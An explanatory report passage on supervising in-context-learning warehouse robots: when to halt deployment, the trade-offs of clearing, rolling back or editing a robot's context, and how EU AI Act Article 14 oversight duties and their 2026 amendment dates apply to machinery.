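Some events should end the deployment even if budget remains. These include any injury, a failed protective function, a person in the closed aisle, signs of tampering, and harm the log did not record. The deployment should also end when the robot reaches the number of runs its training covered.

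The robots should also stop when they lack supervision, for instance if the supervisor is ill or the help queue passes a limit set by the owner, such as five waiting robots. Each robot should finish its current movement and then wait. Those in their first runs should stop first, because they are the most likely to need help. A fire alarm requires a different procedure, because a robot that stops immediately may block the way out. During the power cut, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. The warehouse should mark parking places in advance and rehearse the order in which the robots leave.

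### Clearing the context or rolling it back

A supervisor of these robots can clear a robot's context, an option that supervisors of most other machines do not have. In the set-up of Moeini and colleagues, the policy can adapt only through its context, so clearing the context should remove everything the robot has learned on site, good and bad, before its next action.

This makes clearing the context a fast response to a bad habit, but the robot then has to explore again, so frequent clearing as a general precaution can do more damage than it prevents. If the warehouse robot again fetches two boxes and then five before it gets back to eight, clearing the context means nine fewer boxes and probably another collision with the low crossbar. If the robot makes two contacts in the first run, one in the second and an average of half a contact per run after that, each reset adds two contacts. Clearing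 the context every hour of an eight-hour shift, instead of only at the start, then adds 14 contacts.

Rolling back is a compromise in which the operator saves a copy of the context after each run and restores one from before the trouble began. It is hard to know when that was. Suppose the robot first brushed the glass panel in its second run, and a reviewer noticed the habit in the ninth. A copy from the end of the eighth run would still contain seven runs with the harmful shortcut. The operator should therefore restore the last copy whose runs someone has checked against the real aisle. If inspections are hourly, this loses up to twelve runs of learning.

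Because the context is data, an engineer could also correct it, replacing the zero cost of each brush against the glass with a cost of 1. The robot might then avoid the panel without rediscovering the crossbar. There seems to be no published test of this on a robot, and a policy may perform badly when given a record whose costs do not fit its later actions. Editing the context is technically the same as poisoning it, so it should require the same authority as raising the budget, and the log should keep the original record.

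None of these interventions removes the cause, so the operator has to install the padded rail or correct the cost rule before the next run. The robot should also be stationary with its load on the floor when the context changes, since a policy that loses its record halfway through a lift may suddenly move differently.

Some systems also store what they have learned outside the model's context. RAX keeps programs and notes in files, so clearing the language model's context would leave the old lessons in place. Operators also need to decide whether to reset A-Lag's multiplier, which penalises actions that use up the safety budget after a run that used a lot of it. Resetting the multiplier to zero removes a protection just as the robot begins to explore again.

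### The EU's oversight duties and their dates

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that match its risks and autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

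Most of the procedures for the warehouse serve these aims. The requirement of a safe state is especially useful because it covers both the robot with a raised load and the car blocking an ambulance. But Article 14 doesn't limit the number of robots per supervisor, the waiting time or the connection delay. A site where one person supervises 14 robots could have a stop button for each and still leave a robot waiting 28 minutes. It is debatable whether this would count as effective oversight. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, because knowing about a bias doesn't reliably prevent it.

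The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, changing the dates from which the high-risk duties apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

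Machinery is no longer among those products. According to an official memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the requirements will instead apply to AI in machines through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must adopt further legal acts to add them to that regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, reports that these acts must carry over the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, warns that the effect will depend on the acts' exact content. In the meantime, makers can use recognised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding requirements for machines.

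The 2027 and 2028 dates therefore don't determine when oversight duties modelled on Article 14 will apply to the warehouse robot, although the Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. The maker can still use the article as a checklist now. Article 14 allows the maker to specify measures for the owner to carry out. These should include the maximum number of robots per supervisor and the longest acceptable wait.
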